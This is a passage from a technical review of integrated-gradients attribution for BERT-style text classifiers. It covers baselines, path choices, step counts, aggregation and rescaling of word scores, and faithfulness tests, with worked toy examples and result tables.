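Aghababaei and colleagues compared all four baselines on BERTAgent, the model that scores a text's agency. BERTAgent is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained differently. The latest version of their paper uses 1,600 tweets about Covid-19, 1,500 sentences from IMDB reviews, 1,335 sentences from women's accounts of verbal abuse, and 300 very short tweets. They left the special tokens at the start and end of each text unchanged in the baseline so that they would score zero.

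The best baseline depended on the criterion. The choice made little difference on two deletion tests, which remove either the highest-scoring words or all the others and measure how much the output changes. The mask baseline was consistently the worst on these tests, by a statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equal. The zero baseline gave the output closest to zero at nearly every text length, except for texts of about 10 to 20 tokens, where padding and mean came closer. The mask baseline had the smallest approximation error, with zero just behind and padding and mean last. They chose zero, which was close to the best on every criterion.

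### The case for the mask token

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, recommend the mask token as the baseline for models that have one. They fed a model rows of identical tokens. The output was 1.36 for a single mask token and 1.40 for a single padding token. With 25 tokens it was 0.05 for mask and 0.80 for padding, and with 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12. They suggest that the mask token is neutral because the model learns in pretraining that a mask could hide any word.

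This conflicts with the agency study less than it seems to. Sinha Roy and Kundu compared the outputs for mask and padding but not for zero, and the agency study also found that padding leaves a large output on long texts. The two studies do conflict on the deletion tests, where Sinha Roy and Kundu report better results with mask. However, their main comparison is between a new path with a mask baseline and older methods with a padding baseline, so it does not isolate the effect of the mask.

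The tests also remove words differently. Aghababaei's thesis on the agency work includes the code, which deletes tokens and joins the remaining text. Sinha Roy and Kundu describe masking the highest-scoring words in two of their three tests. Scores computed from a mask baseline describe the change from a masked text to the real one, so they should have an advantage when the test inserts masks. This could explain the disagreement, but confirming it would require comparing both kinds of removal on one model.

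When the printed code keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, it discards the start token, whose score is zero by design. BERTAgent computes its output from the vector at the start of the text, so the results of this test are hard to interpret for any baseline. The other test keeps the start token, and the mask baseline came last there too, so that finding doesn't depend on the flawed test.

The argument for a mask baseline is stronger for a model trained entirely to fill in masked text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, the eight-billion-parameter Steerling-8B, on texts with anything from a few to nearly all of their tokens hidden. They use IG with a mask baseline on the grounds that the model has learned to treat a mask as "no information at this position". Models that predict the next word have no mask token,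 and Madsen and colleagues argue that these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

That reasoning applies only partly to BERT-type classifiers. BERT's pretraining hides about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text, and fine-tuning normally hides none, so a text made entirely of masks is unfamiliar to the finished classifier. The model also saw masks and words in training but never a vector halfway between them, so Madsen and colleagues' description of the path from mask to word as states the model was trained on is strictly true only of its two ends. For a fine-tuned classifier like BERTAgent, the zero baseline has slightly better support. Repeating the analysis with the mask baseline takes little extra work, and a correlation with human ratings that appears under only one of the two baselines deserves little confidence.

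### Points on the path that are no word

Every baseline has the problem that real words' embeddings are scattered points, so most vectors on the straight line from one of them to the baseline don't represent any word. The classifier has an output and a gradient at these vectors, but nothing in its training determined what they should be. IG averages these gradients along with the meaningful ones.

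Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path close to real words. Their method starts at the word's embedding and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for the next point on the path. Each coordinate may only move towards the baseline, so the method adjusts any coordinate of the chosen neighbour that breaks this rule. It then repeats the search from the resulting point. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment. On BERT and SST-2, this reduced the average distance from the path to the nearest word from 0.302 to 0.249, so the path still does not pass exactly through real words.

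Sinha Roy and Kundu observed that such a path can stray from the straight line. Their *uniform discretized IG* first marks evenly spaced points on the line and then looks for a word near each one. Both papers report how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the top 20 per cent of words are removed, where a larger fall is better.

| Model and dataset | IG (Sanyal and Ren) | Discretized, greedy (Sanyal and Ren) | IG (Sinha Roy and Kundu) | Discretized (Sinha Roy and Kundu) | Uniform discretized (Sinha Roy and Kundu) |
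|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.248 | 0.310 | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.389 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.182 | 0.319 | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.365 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.273 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.107 | 0.221 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.222 | 0.218 | | | |
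| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.226 | 0.198 | | | |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.149 | 0.148 | | | |

The original discretized method clearly helped on DistilBERT and BERT in Sanyal and Ren's experiments. When Sinha Roy and Kundu ran it, most of the gain on IMDB disappeared, and on BERT the method did slightly worse than plain IG on two of the three datasets. On RoBERTa it never helped by this measure. The uniform version looks better, but some of its advantage may come from the mask baseline.

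Discretized paths also lose much of the completeness that made IG attractive. Their scores add up in theory, but a few large jumps between words approximate an integral only crudely. On the sentiment datasets, Sinha Roy and Kundu measured median errors of 30 to 110 per cent for the original method and 15 to 31 per cent for their own, far above the 5 per cent that Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for. Aghababaei and colleagues left discretized paths out of their comparison because of the computation required and the lack of consistent improvement on RoBERTa, a choice that seems right for a RoBERTa classifier.

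Another concern about the straight path is that it changes all the word embeddings together, so the classifier processes a whole sentence of embeddings that lie between the baseline and the real words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the others fixed. The scores no longer sum to the total change in the classifier's output, because each word has its own baseline.

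With this method, completeness still holds along each separate path, so a word's entries add up to the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. Two forward passes give the same number without any gradients. In the toy classifier, with zero in place of the mask, the probability scores are 0.011, −0.002 and 0.383, which sum to 0.393 rather than 0.482. The difference from ordinary IG is larger when words duplicate each other. If the review contains "wonderful" twice, the sequential method gives each one 0.017, because the other keeps the probability high, whereas ordinary IG gives each 0.237.

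Aghababaei and colleagues compared ordinary IG with sequential IG, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by combining gradients from several sampled baselines. The times are for the very short tweets.

| Method | Seconds per text | Result on the two deletion tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential IG | 4.66 | No better than IG, except on one test with texts of up to about 10 tokens |
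| IG | 0.45 | Best choice overall |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 | Worse than both on all four datasets |
| GradientSHAP | 0.047 | Worse than both on all four datasets |

They ran sequential IG with a zero baseline, although Enguehard had recommended the mask token, and on the longer texts they used 50 steps for sequential IG and 300 for ordinary IG. So this was not quite a test of Enguehard's proposal, but sequential IG took ten times as much computation for no visible gain, which is a good reason to prefer ordinary IG.

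The ranking may not hold for other models. In Sanyal and Ren's experiments, GradientSHAP also did worse than IG on RoBERTa, but on BERT it did better on IMDB (0.190 to 0.107) and Rotten Tomatoes (0.235 to 0.203). On the same two datasets, gradient times input scored about the same as IG on BERT (0.102 and 0.204), but IG scored at least twice as high on DistilBERT and RoBERTa, so avoiding saturation evidently matters more in some classifiers than in others.

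### How many steps a text needs

Published work on text classification has used between 10 and 1,000 steps, usually with the same number for a whole dataset. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, tested whether one number is enough. They used the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets, with 100 texts for each combination, and measured the *approximation error*, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output, as a fraction of that change. Their baseline was the input for which the classifier was least certain of the class.

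For the large BERT on news articles, the error was within 5 per cent for more than 60 of the 100 texts by 100 steps, and for 98 by 1,000. In each of the twelve combinations, 95 to 100 texts were within 5 per cent by 1,000 steps. The remaining few were far off, some with errors still above 700 per cent at 5,000 steps. For some texts, the error jumped up and down as the number of steps grew.

This happens because the gradients along the path are close to zero for most of the way and then spike over a short stretch, whose position varies from text to text. If the spike is at $\alpha = 0.15$ and the steps fall on 0.1 and 0.2, the sum misses it. One text had a large error at 270 steps because no step landed on the spike, but a small one at 870. The toy classifier makes the sum look too accurate, because its gradient changes smoothly. Gauss–Legendre integration, which uses unevenly spaced points,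 is very accurate for smooth curves, but Makino and colleagues found it consistently worse here than evenly spaced steps.

The largest percentage errors probably exaggerate the problem. When the output at the text is close to the output at the baseline, the error formula divides by a small number, so a modest absolute error becomes a huge relative one. But the errors still distorted the results in the real classifiers. They fell mainly on a few words, some of which received large scores that disappeared with a better choice of steps. In the toy example, by contrast, using too few steps shrinks every word's score by the same proportion, without changing the ranking.

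Aghababaei and colleagues' tests with 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 steps show how easily one could overlook this. Their deletion tests gave almost identical curves at every setting. Only the approximation error improved with more steps, and they chose 300 because the error levelled off at around that number for the zero and mask baselines. Deletion tests depend on which words rank highest, and they average over many texts. A correlation with human ratings also uses the sizes of the scores, so a few texts with extreme values can distort it, particularly for words that occur only once or twice.

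Makino and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps for each text, for instance by doubling it, until the error settles. Most texts then need few steps, and the extra computation goes to the difficult ones. Because the error fluctuates as steps are added, it can fall below 5 per cent by chance, so it is safer to also require that the individual word scores barely change from one doubling to the next.

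## Getting one score per word and putting texts on a common scale

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both give a score for every entry of every token's embedding, or 768 scores per token in the smaller BERT. A concreteness rating is a single number for a whole word. To compare the two, researchers have to reduce each token's scores to one number, combine the scores for the pieces of split words, decide which direction counts as positive and, often, rescale the scores within each text. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a toolkit for explaining text-generating models, describes such aggregation as fundamental but often overlooked. Each step can change the correlation with human ratings, and sometimes its sign.

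### From many scores per token to one

For "soup was wonderful", the toy classifier's logit gives each word two scores, one per entry of its embedding. To *reduce* them to one number, one can add them up, take the length of the vector they form (the L2 norm) or add up their absolute values (the L1 norm).

| Word | Scores per entry | Sum | L2 norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 2.0, −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 3.5 |
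| was | 0.4, −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| wonderful | 3.0, 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.06 | 3.6 |

"Soup" has 14 per cent of the score of "wonderful" under the sum, 82 per cent under the L2 norm and 97 per cent under the L1 norm. The two scores for "soup" largely cancel in the logit, and only the sum reflects this. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compares the L2 norm with the mean. The mean divides every token's sum by the same number of entries, so it gives the same correlations as the sum.

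Cancellation can have a larger effect in a real embedding. With 768 entries, the absolute value of the sum can be anywhere from zero to about 28 times the L2 norm.

The norm of these scores also depends on the choice of axes for the embeddings, which has no effect on the classifier. Suppose we rotate the axes of the toy embeddings so that the first axis points along the weights, and rotate the weights to match. Every text keeps its logit, and the sums stay at 0.5, −0.1 and 3.6. But each word's second score becomes zero, so the norm for "soup" drops from 2.5 to 0.5. The gradient norm does not have this problem because rotation does not change the gradient's length.

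Choosing between the sum and the L2 norm can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose people rate "soup" 5 out of 5 for concreteness, and "was" and "wonderful" 2 each. Across these three words, the ratings have a Pearson correlation of −0.36 with the sums and +0.30 with the L2 norms.

Norms still have uses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, took the L2 norm of integrated-gradients scores because they only needed to pick out each review's most important words. In most of Zaman and Belinkov's tests, the norm also gave scores that were more consistent across translations of a sentence than the mean did. However, a norm doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes a label. Anyone who wants unsigned scores can sum a word's values first and then take the absolute value. In the toy example this gives 0.5, 0.1 and 3.6, so the score for "soup" reflects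 only its net effect.

### From tokens to words

Tokenizers split many of the words in lists of human ratings into pieces. In the court decisions examined in Belew's *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), BERT's tokenizer cut "affidavit" into four pieces and "circumstantial" into five. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* notes that the pieces of one word can have different scores, which makes the results hard to read. The pieces are fairly easy to rejoin because tokenizers mark which ones begin or continue a word. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) rejoins them for a RoBERTa classifier and strips punctuation from the edges of words. Otherwise, "soup" followed by a comma would not match "soup" in a list of ratings.

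It is less obvious how to combine the scores. If the three pieces of "unmotivated" score −0.9, 0.3 and −1.2, their sum is −1.8, their mean is −0.6 and their maximum is 0.3.

Summing is the natural way to combine signed token scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* sums the Shapley values of a word's tokens so that the word scores have the same total as the token scores, and *More Than Words* (2021) applies the same reasoning to integrated gradients and to units longer than a word. Zaman and Belinkov also sum scores across words when they compare translations, so that the score of "8pm" in English is compared with the combined score of "20" and "Uhr" in German.

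Averaging prevents a word from gaining importance merely by having more tokens. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, study models that read scanned documents as both text and images. They average a word's scores over its tokens so that they can compare words fairly with patches of the image. They note that such choices critically affect the explanations and that the literature on their task offers no principled guidelines. In a correlation across words, however, averaging understates the total effect of a word with several tokens. "Unmotivated" lowered the output by 1.8, but averaging reduces this to 0.6.

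Taking the maximum is safe only for scores that are never negative. With signed scores, the maximum for "unmotivated" comes from the one piece with the opposite sign to the other two, so the word gets the wrong sign. Chiang and Lee take the maximum of norms. *Learning to Explain* (2026) also takes the maximum, to compare scores with words that people have marked.

Adding the norms of a word's pieces inflates the scores of rare words, because tokenizers split them more often than common ones. If every piece had a norm of 1, "circumstantial", which is split into five pieces, would score 5, and "court", which is left whole, would score 1. The order of the steps also matters for norms, though not for sums. Suppose one piece has the scores (2.0, −1.5) and the next has (−2.0, 1.5). Adding the pieces and then taking the norm gives 0, but taking each norm first and then adding gives 5.

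*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that reports word scores by default because pieces and special tokens can be hard to interpret. Special tokens such as BERT's start token have no human concreteness ratings, so they drop out of the correlation, but they can still affect it through rescaling. If the start token has the largest score in a text, dividing by that score makes every word's score smaller than it would be without the token. Removing special tokens before rescaling is therefore safer.

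Integrated gradients gives special tokens a score of zero if the baseline leaves them unchanged, as it does in *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for Captum, a widely used attribution library. A tutorial for TextAttack, a library for attacking text classifiers, instead uses a baseline with token number 0 at every position, including the first and last, which hold special tokens. The special tokens can then receive nonzero scores, which are included in the rescaling.

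### Which direction is positive

A positive score means that a word raised the chosen output, so the sign depends on which output is chosen. In a second review, "soup was tepid", the three words contribute 0.5, −0.1 and −0.6 to the logit for "positive". The logit is −0.2, so the classifier labels the review negative. Scores for the class "negative" are the same numbers with their signs reversed.

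Words can be scored for the same class in every text or for whichever class the classifier predicted. The worked example on the PyPI page for the Python package transformers-interpret uses the predicted class. Scoring for the predicted class gives "soup" 0.5 in the first review and −0.5 in the second, although it had the same effect on the classifier in both. Any correlation with human ratings then involves a word's support for the predicted class, not for a positive review. With more than two classes, there are more options because each word can have a score for every class. Poché and colleagues, for example, demonstrate their library on an emotion classifier with six classes.

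One can also use the class that is correct according to the dataset, as Chiang and Lee do. This makes little difference for an accurate classifier, but when the classifier is wrong, a word that supported its decision tends to get a negative score. Zaman and Belinkov compare attribution of the top prediction with attribution of the *loss*, the error that training reduces. A word that helps the classifier reach the right answer lowers the loss, so it gets a negative score.

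The signs of the scores can be confusing in practice. Belew applied integrated gradients to an ordinary BERT and three versions trained on legal texts. In one task, the models had to recognise sentences in which a court overrules an earlier decision. In the other, CaseHOLD, they had to choose which of five statements described the ruling in a cited case. The average sum of a text's scores was positive for all four models on the first task (0.54 to 1.84) and negative for all four on the second (−0.05 to −3.53).

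On CaseHOLD, totals were mostly negative for examples the models got right and positive for those they got wrong. The pattern was very clear in the ordinary BERT and absent in one of the legal models. Belew attributes it to the calculation taking the labels as input, which reverses the gradient's direction between correct and incorrect examples. That explains why the two groups differ, but not why the correct examples have the negative totals.

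Attributing the loss would produce this pattern and is one possible explanation of Belew's result. The loss here is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. For "soup was wonderful" with the correct label "positive", the loss falls from 0.69 at a baseline of zeros to 0.02 at the full text, so the integrated-gradients scores sum to −0.67. If the correct label were "negative", the loss would rise from 0.69 to 4.02 and the scores would sum to +3.33. A correlation between such scores and human ratings would therefore partly reflect how often the classifier was right on texts containing each word. Researchers can check for this problem by scoring a few texts with obvious sentiment and confirming that "wonderful" gets a positive score where it should.

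### Rescaling each text

Raw scores add up to very different totals in different texts, so people often divide each text's scores by some measure of their size. Rescaling makes displays easier to read. Seldon's *integrated gradients transformers*, a tutorial for another explanation library, sets its colours by the largest absolute score in each text. Rescaling can also help when comparing methods, because their scores can differ widely in size. For this reason, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, takes absolute values and rescales every map of scores to run from 0 to 1.

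Software tutorials commonly divide a text's word scores by their L2 norm. The Captum and TextAttack tutorials both add up each token's scores and then divide by this norm. The package on PyPI apparently does the same, since the squares of all the scores in its example, "I love you, I like you", add up to 1. In that example, "love" scores 0.779 and the first "you" 0.386. Someone who uses such scores may not realise that they are already rescaled.

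Rescaled scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Captum's BERT tutorial prints an "attribution score" of 1.43 for one output and 2.00 for another, but these are sums of rescaled scores, so their size depends on how the scores are spread over the tokens. The same calculation gives 1.10 for "soup was wonderful", although the words raised the logit by 4. *DePass* (2025), which attributes a language model's output by a different method, reports both raw and rescaled scores, and only the raw ones sum to the logit.

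The table shows the word scores for the two soup reviews under several kinds of *score normalisation*. "Tepid" has an invented concreteness rating of 3, and the other ratings are unchanged. The last three columns give Pearson's correlation between scores and ratings for each review separately and for all six words together.

| Scaling | "soup" in the wonderful review | "soup" in the tepid review | Correlation, wonderful review | Correlation, tepid review | Correlation, pooled |
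|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.36 | 0.69 | −0.18 |
| Divide by largest absolute score | 0.14 | 0.83 | −0.36 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Divide by L2 norm | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Divide by signed sum | 0.13 | −2.50 | −0.36 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| Absolute values | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.41 | 0.62 | −0.27 |
| Negatives set to zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Negatives set to zero, then divide by sum | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.38 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

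The pooled correlation ranges from −0.50 to 0.30, although the classifier, texts, attribution method and ratings stay the same. Dividing by the signed sum gives the most extreme result. This division is meant to turn scores into shares of the output, and it does so for the first review, where "soup" supplied an eighth of the logit. In the second review, the scores nearly cancel and sum to −0.2, so dividing by the sum gives "soup" a share of −250 per cent and reverses the sign of every word's score.

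Dividing by a positive number cannot change the correlation within a text, because Pearson's correlation is unaffected when one multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. Pooling breaks this rule, because each text has its own divisor. Write $a_{ki}$ for the score of word $i$ in text $k$, $x_{ki}$ for its rating, $\bar{x}$ for the average rating over all the words and $c_k$ for the factor that multiplies text $k$. The sign of the pooled correlation is the sign of

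$$\sum_k c_k \sum_i (x_{ki}-\bar{x})\,a_{ki}$$

Without scaling, the wonderful review contributes −3.17 and the tepid review 1.13, for a total of −2.03. Scaling by the largest score divides the first contribution by 3.6 and the second by only 0.6, which changes them to −0.88 and 1.89 and the total to 1.01. Rescaling therefore gives more weight to texts with small scores, which may be texts where the classifier detected little evidence.

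When a text's scores are all close to zero and mostly approximation error, rescaling still gives a 1 or −1 to the word whose score is furthest from zero. Captum's code for displaying image scores prints a warning when the divisor is below 0.00001. It also caps the largest scores at 1 so that a few outliers don't make the other colours too faint, but capping would distort a correlation.

Averaging each word's scores over many texts before computing the correlation does not avoid the issue. The average for "soup" is 14 per cent of the score of "wonderful" on the raw scores, but 49 per cent after dividing by the largest score in each text. Spearman's correlation is less sensitive in this example because it uses only the order of the scores. Over the six pooled words, it is 0.13 on the raw scores and 0.12 after the division, but it falls to −0.34 with the signed sum.

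Unlike rescaling, taking absolute values or setting negatives to zero changes some words' scores relative to others in the same text, so it alters the correlations within texts as well as the pooled one. In the tepid review, setting negatives to zero leaves "soup", the most concrete word, as the only one with a nonzero score. This raises the correlation to 0.94, but the word that decided the label now has a score of zero.

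### An effect that depended on the scaling

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Murali Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) shows with real data how much the choice can matter. It models a 1999 experiment in which people looked at a picture while listening to a sentence. One picture showed a boy, a cake and several toys. When people heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before it was mentioned. When they heard "The boy will move", which fits the toys as well as the cake, they did not.

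Murali Shankar and colleagues used a method related to integrated gradients to score how strongly CLIP matched each word with each part of the picture. They measured how much higher the cake scored than the other objects did on average. If the scores follow the same pattern as human gaze, this gap should be larger after "eat" than after "move". The researchers tested four CLIP models on 18 pictures, with four ways of normalising the scores.

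| Normalisation | Models with a significant effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | −4.42 to 0.23 |
| Negatives set to zero | 4 of 4 | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Lowest score shifted to zero | 3 of 4 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Softmax | 2 of 4 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

They conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task. But much of the improvement may have come from putting the 18 pictures on a common scale, which would stop a few pictures with very large scores from dominating the average. Shifting all the objects' scores by the same amount cannot change the gap between the cake and the others. Since shifting did change the results, that version must also have included some rescaling, as the version without negatives did. Keeping the negative scores and rescaling in the same way would separate the two explanations.

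Murali Shankar and colleagues also chose their normalisation after comparing the results. They set negative scores to zero in their main analysis because this worked best, so its significance levels are probably too favourable. They left out a fifth model, which gave the target object a negative score as soon as the verb appeared. But they published the results for all four normalisations, so readers can see that the effect does not depend on one particular formula but disappears in the raw scores.

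### Matching the scale to the question

To test whether concrete words push a classifier towards a certain class, the most suitable scores are raw sums on that class's logit, with the same class used for every text. These keep the direction and size of each word's contribution. Their absolute values can be used to test whether concrete words have more influence regardless of direction. Signed scores could have zero correlation with concreteness even if concrete words had all the influence, provided that they raised the output as often as they lowered it.

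When the question is which words matter most *within* a text, regardless of how strong the text's overall score is, the cleanest approach is to compute a correlation for each text and average the results. Zaman and Belinkov do this when they compare a sentence's scores with those of its translations. In the soup example, the average correlation is 0.16 whether one uses the raw scores or divides them by the largest score or the L2 norm. Three words are far too few for a meaningful correlation, and very short texts are a problem for this design in general.

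Raw scores are not comparable between classifiers, because one classifier's logits may be several times larger than another's. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by a single number, such as their standard deviation over the whole dataset, puts them on a common scale without changing any correlation. Dividing by the signed sum of a text's scores is best kept for describing a single text whose sum is well away from zero.

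Setting negative scores to zero makes sense when the human data have no counterpart to them. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) makes this argument for eye movements over images, since people can't look at a region for a negative amount of time. Concreteness ratings are never negative either, but a correlation does not require both variables to have the same range, so there is no need to discard the words that counted against the label. Discarding them would be a mistake when comparing a sentiment classifier's scores with ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is), because they would include most of the unpleasant words in every positive review.

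## Testing whether the scores reflect the classifier

A correlation between attribution scores and human ratings can be used to study a classifier only if the scores reflect how the classifier works. If the scores are mostly noise, the correlation can be near zero even when the classifier uses concreteness. A clear correlation can also mislead, because the scores may follow something unrelated to the classifier's decisions, such as the length of a word's embedding. Comparing the scores with human ratings can't distinguish these cases, so it makes sense to test the scores for faithfulness first.

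### Removing the top words or keeping only them

The most common tests are *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of seven datasets. Let $r$ be the highest-scoring tokens in a text $x$, and let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class $j$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

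Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top tokens are removed, so high values are good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top tokens are kept, so low values are good. For "soup was wonderful", the toy classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.982. The table shows the results for methods that rank different words first.

| Word ranked first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
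|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.383 | 0.009 |
| soup | 0.011 | 0.360 |
| was | −0.002 | 0.507 |

Removing one word can understate its importance, as in the review that contains "wonderful" twice. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results, so the outcome depends less on any single cut-off. They also report results for random scores, because the numbers are hard to interpret without that comparison.

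For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random scores, 0.129 for attention weights, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME, which deletes or masks random words in a text many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well the scores agreed with passages that people had marked. Attention weights agreed best and LIME worst, so choosing a method by its agreement with people would have meant choosing the one with the lowest comprehensiveness of the three.

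LIME has a built-in advantage because it computes its scores by removing words, as the test does. A high result therefore partly reflects a method's similarity to the test.

### Texts unlike the training data

A classifier learns from whole reviews, so its training doesn't determine how it should treat a review with a fifth of its words missing. The probability may fall because an important word is gone or because the remaining text is unlike the training texts. Retraining the classifier on incomplete reviews would remove the second cause, but the test would then be of a different classifier.

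*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far a classifier's behavior on incomplete texts can distort the results. It adds a detector for incomplete texts and changes the classifier's output only on those. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 on complete texts stayed at 58.2. Without the detector, ordinary gradient scores had reached only 0.15. This classifier was altered deliberately, but two ordinary classifiers can also behave alike on complete reviews and differently on incomplete ones.

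Madsen and colleagues build this problem into their definition of faithfulness. They consider scores faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask, and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions, and the interventions must not take the model outside what it was trained on. They argue that gradients fail the first condition, because people have larger changes in mind, such as removing a word, and that deletion-based methods fail the second. This definition is practical for word studies because researchers must decide which change they care about before they test anything.

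### Controlling how much text remains

The results of deletion tests also depend on how much text they remove. This matters most for a 2024 variant that uses the scores themselves instead of their ranking. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise replaces the embedding with zeros. The test therefore keeps more of the text for attribution methods whose rescaled scores are higher on average.

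Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured the effect on IMDB reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average, and integrated gradients kept 18. On this version of sufficiency, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients got 0.089.

Their remedy is to raise all of a text's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $n$ tokens:

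$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first method keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 1. Squaring the first method's scores gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, which lowers its average to 1.01 words without changing the order of the scores. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and report the area under the curve. The comparison between methods is then fair, but the classifier still has to process unfamiliar input, since the texts have zeros in place of words.

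### Comparing different classifiers

Raw comprehensiveness can't show whether scores are more faithful for one classifier than for another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Normalized AOPC* with two linear models. Each model has four features, all with the value 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. In a linear model with these feature values, the correct attribution scores are the weights, so the correct ranking is known.

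Removing the first model's features one at a time, starting with the most important, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average of these totals, 0.75, is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The AOPC for the second model is 0.90, because one feature accounts for most of its output. The second model's scores therefore look better, even though both sets of scores are perfect.

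Interactions between features also change the lowest and highest averages that any scores could achieve. Edin and colleagues searched all possible orders of removal to find these limits.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight spread over the features | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Linear, one dominant feature | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either feature of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both features of a pair are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 |

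Normalized AOPC expresses a result as its position between these limits:

$$\text{normalised} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both linear models then get the perfect result of 1. Trying every order is possible only for very short texts, so for longer ones Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. For BERT on one graphics processor, the search took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text.

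The highest achievable result varies as much among real classifiers as among the toy ones. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, so a raw result of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising often changed which classifier seemed to have the most faithful scores, and Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared classifiers without normalising. It hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods within one classifier. The extra computation is therefore necessary when comparing classifiers, such as a sentiment classifier and a toxicity classifier, but not when choosing a method for a single classifier.

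### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues avoid deletion by training a classifier for which they already know the most important tokens. They take texts from an ordinary dataset, insert invented tokens at random places and label each text by a rule that ignores its original content. Adding these examples makes the dataset 20 per cent larger.

Bastings and colleagues use three kinds of rule. With a *single token*, the label is 0 if the text contains "#0" and 1 if it contains "#1". With a *token in context*, the same rule applies only if another invented token is also present. With an *ordered pair*, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the two-token rules, they also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier has to learn the combination.

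They applied each rule to three datasets: SST-2 (sentences of about 20 tokens), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long), and a collection of Wikipedia comments (9 per cent of them toxic). For each of the nine combinations of rule and dataset, they trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM, an older network that reads a text one token at a time.

Before scoring any words, the researchers checked that the classifiers used the planted tokens. On test sets containing only planted examples, the BERT classifiers averaged 99.9 per cent accuracy and the LSTMs nearly 100 per cent. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50 per cent on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

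An attribution method should then rank the planted tokens highest. Precision is the share of planted tokens that appear in first place, or in the first two places for the two-token rules. Random scores had a precision of 0.10 or less. The table gives the range of precision across datasets, and in the two-token columns the range also covers both rules.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
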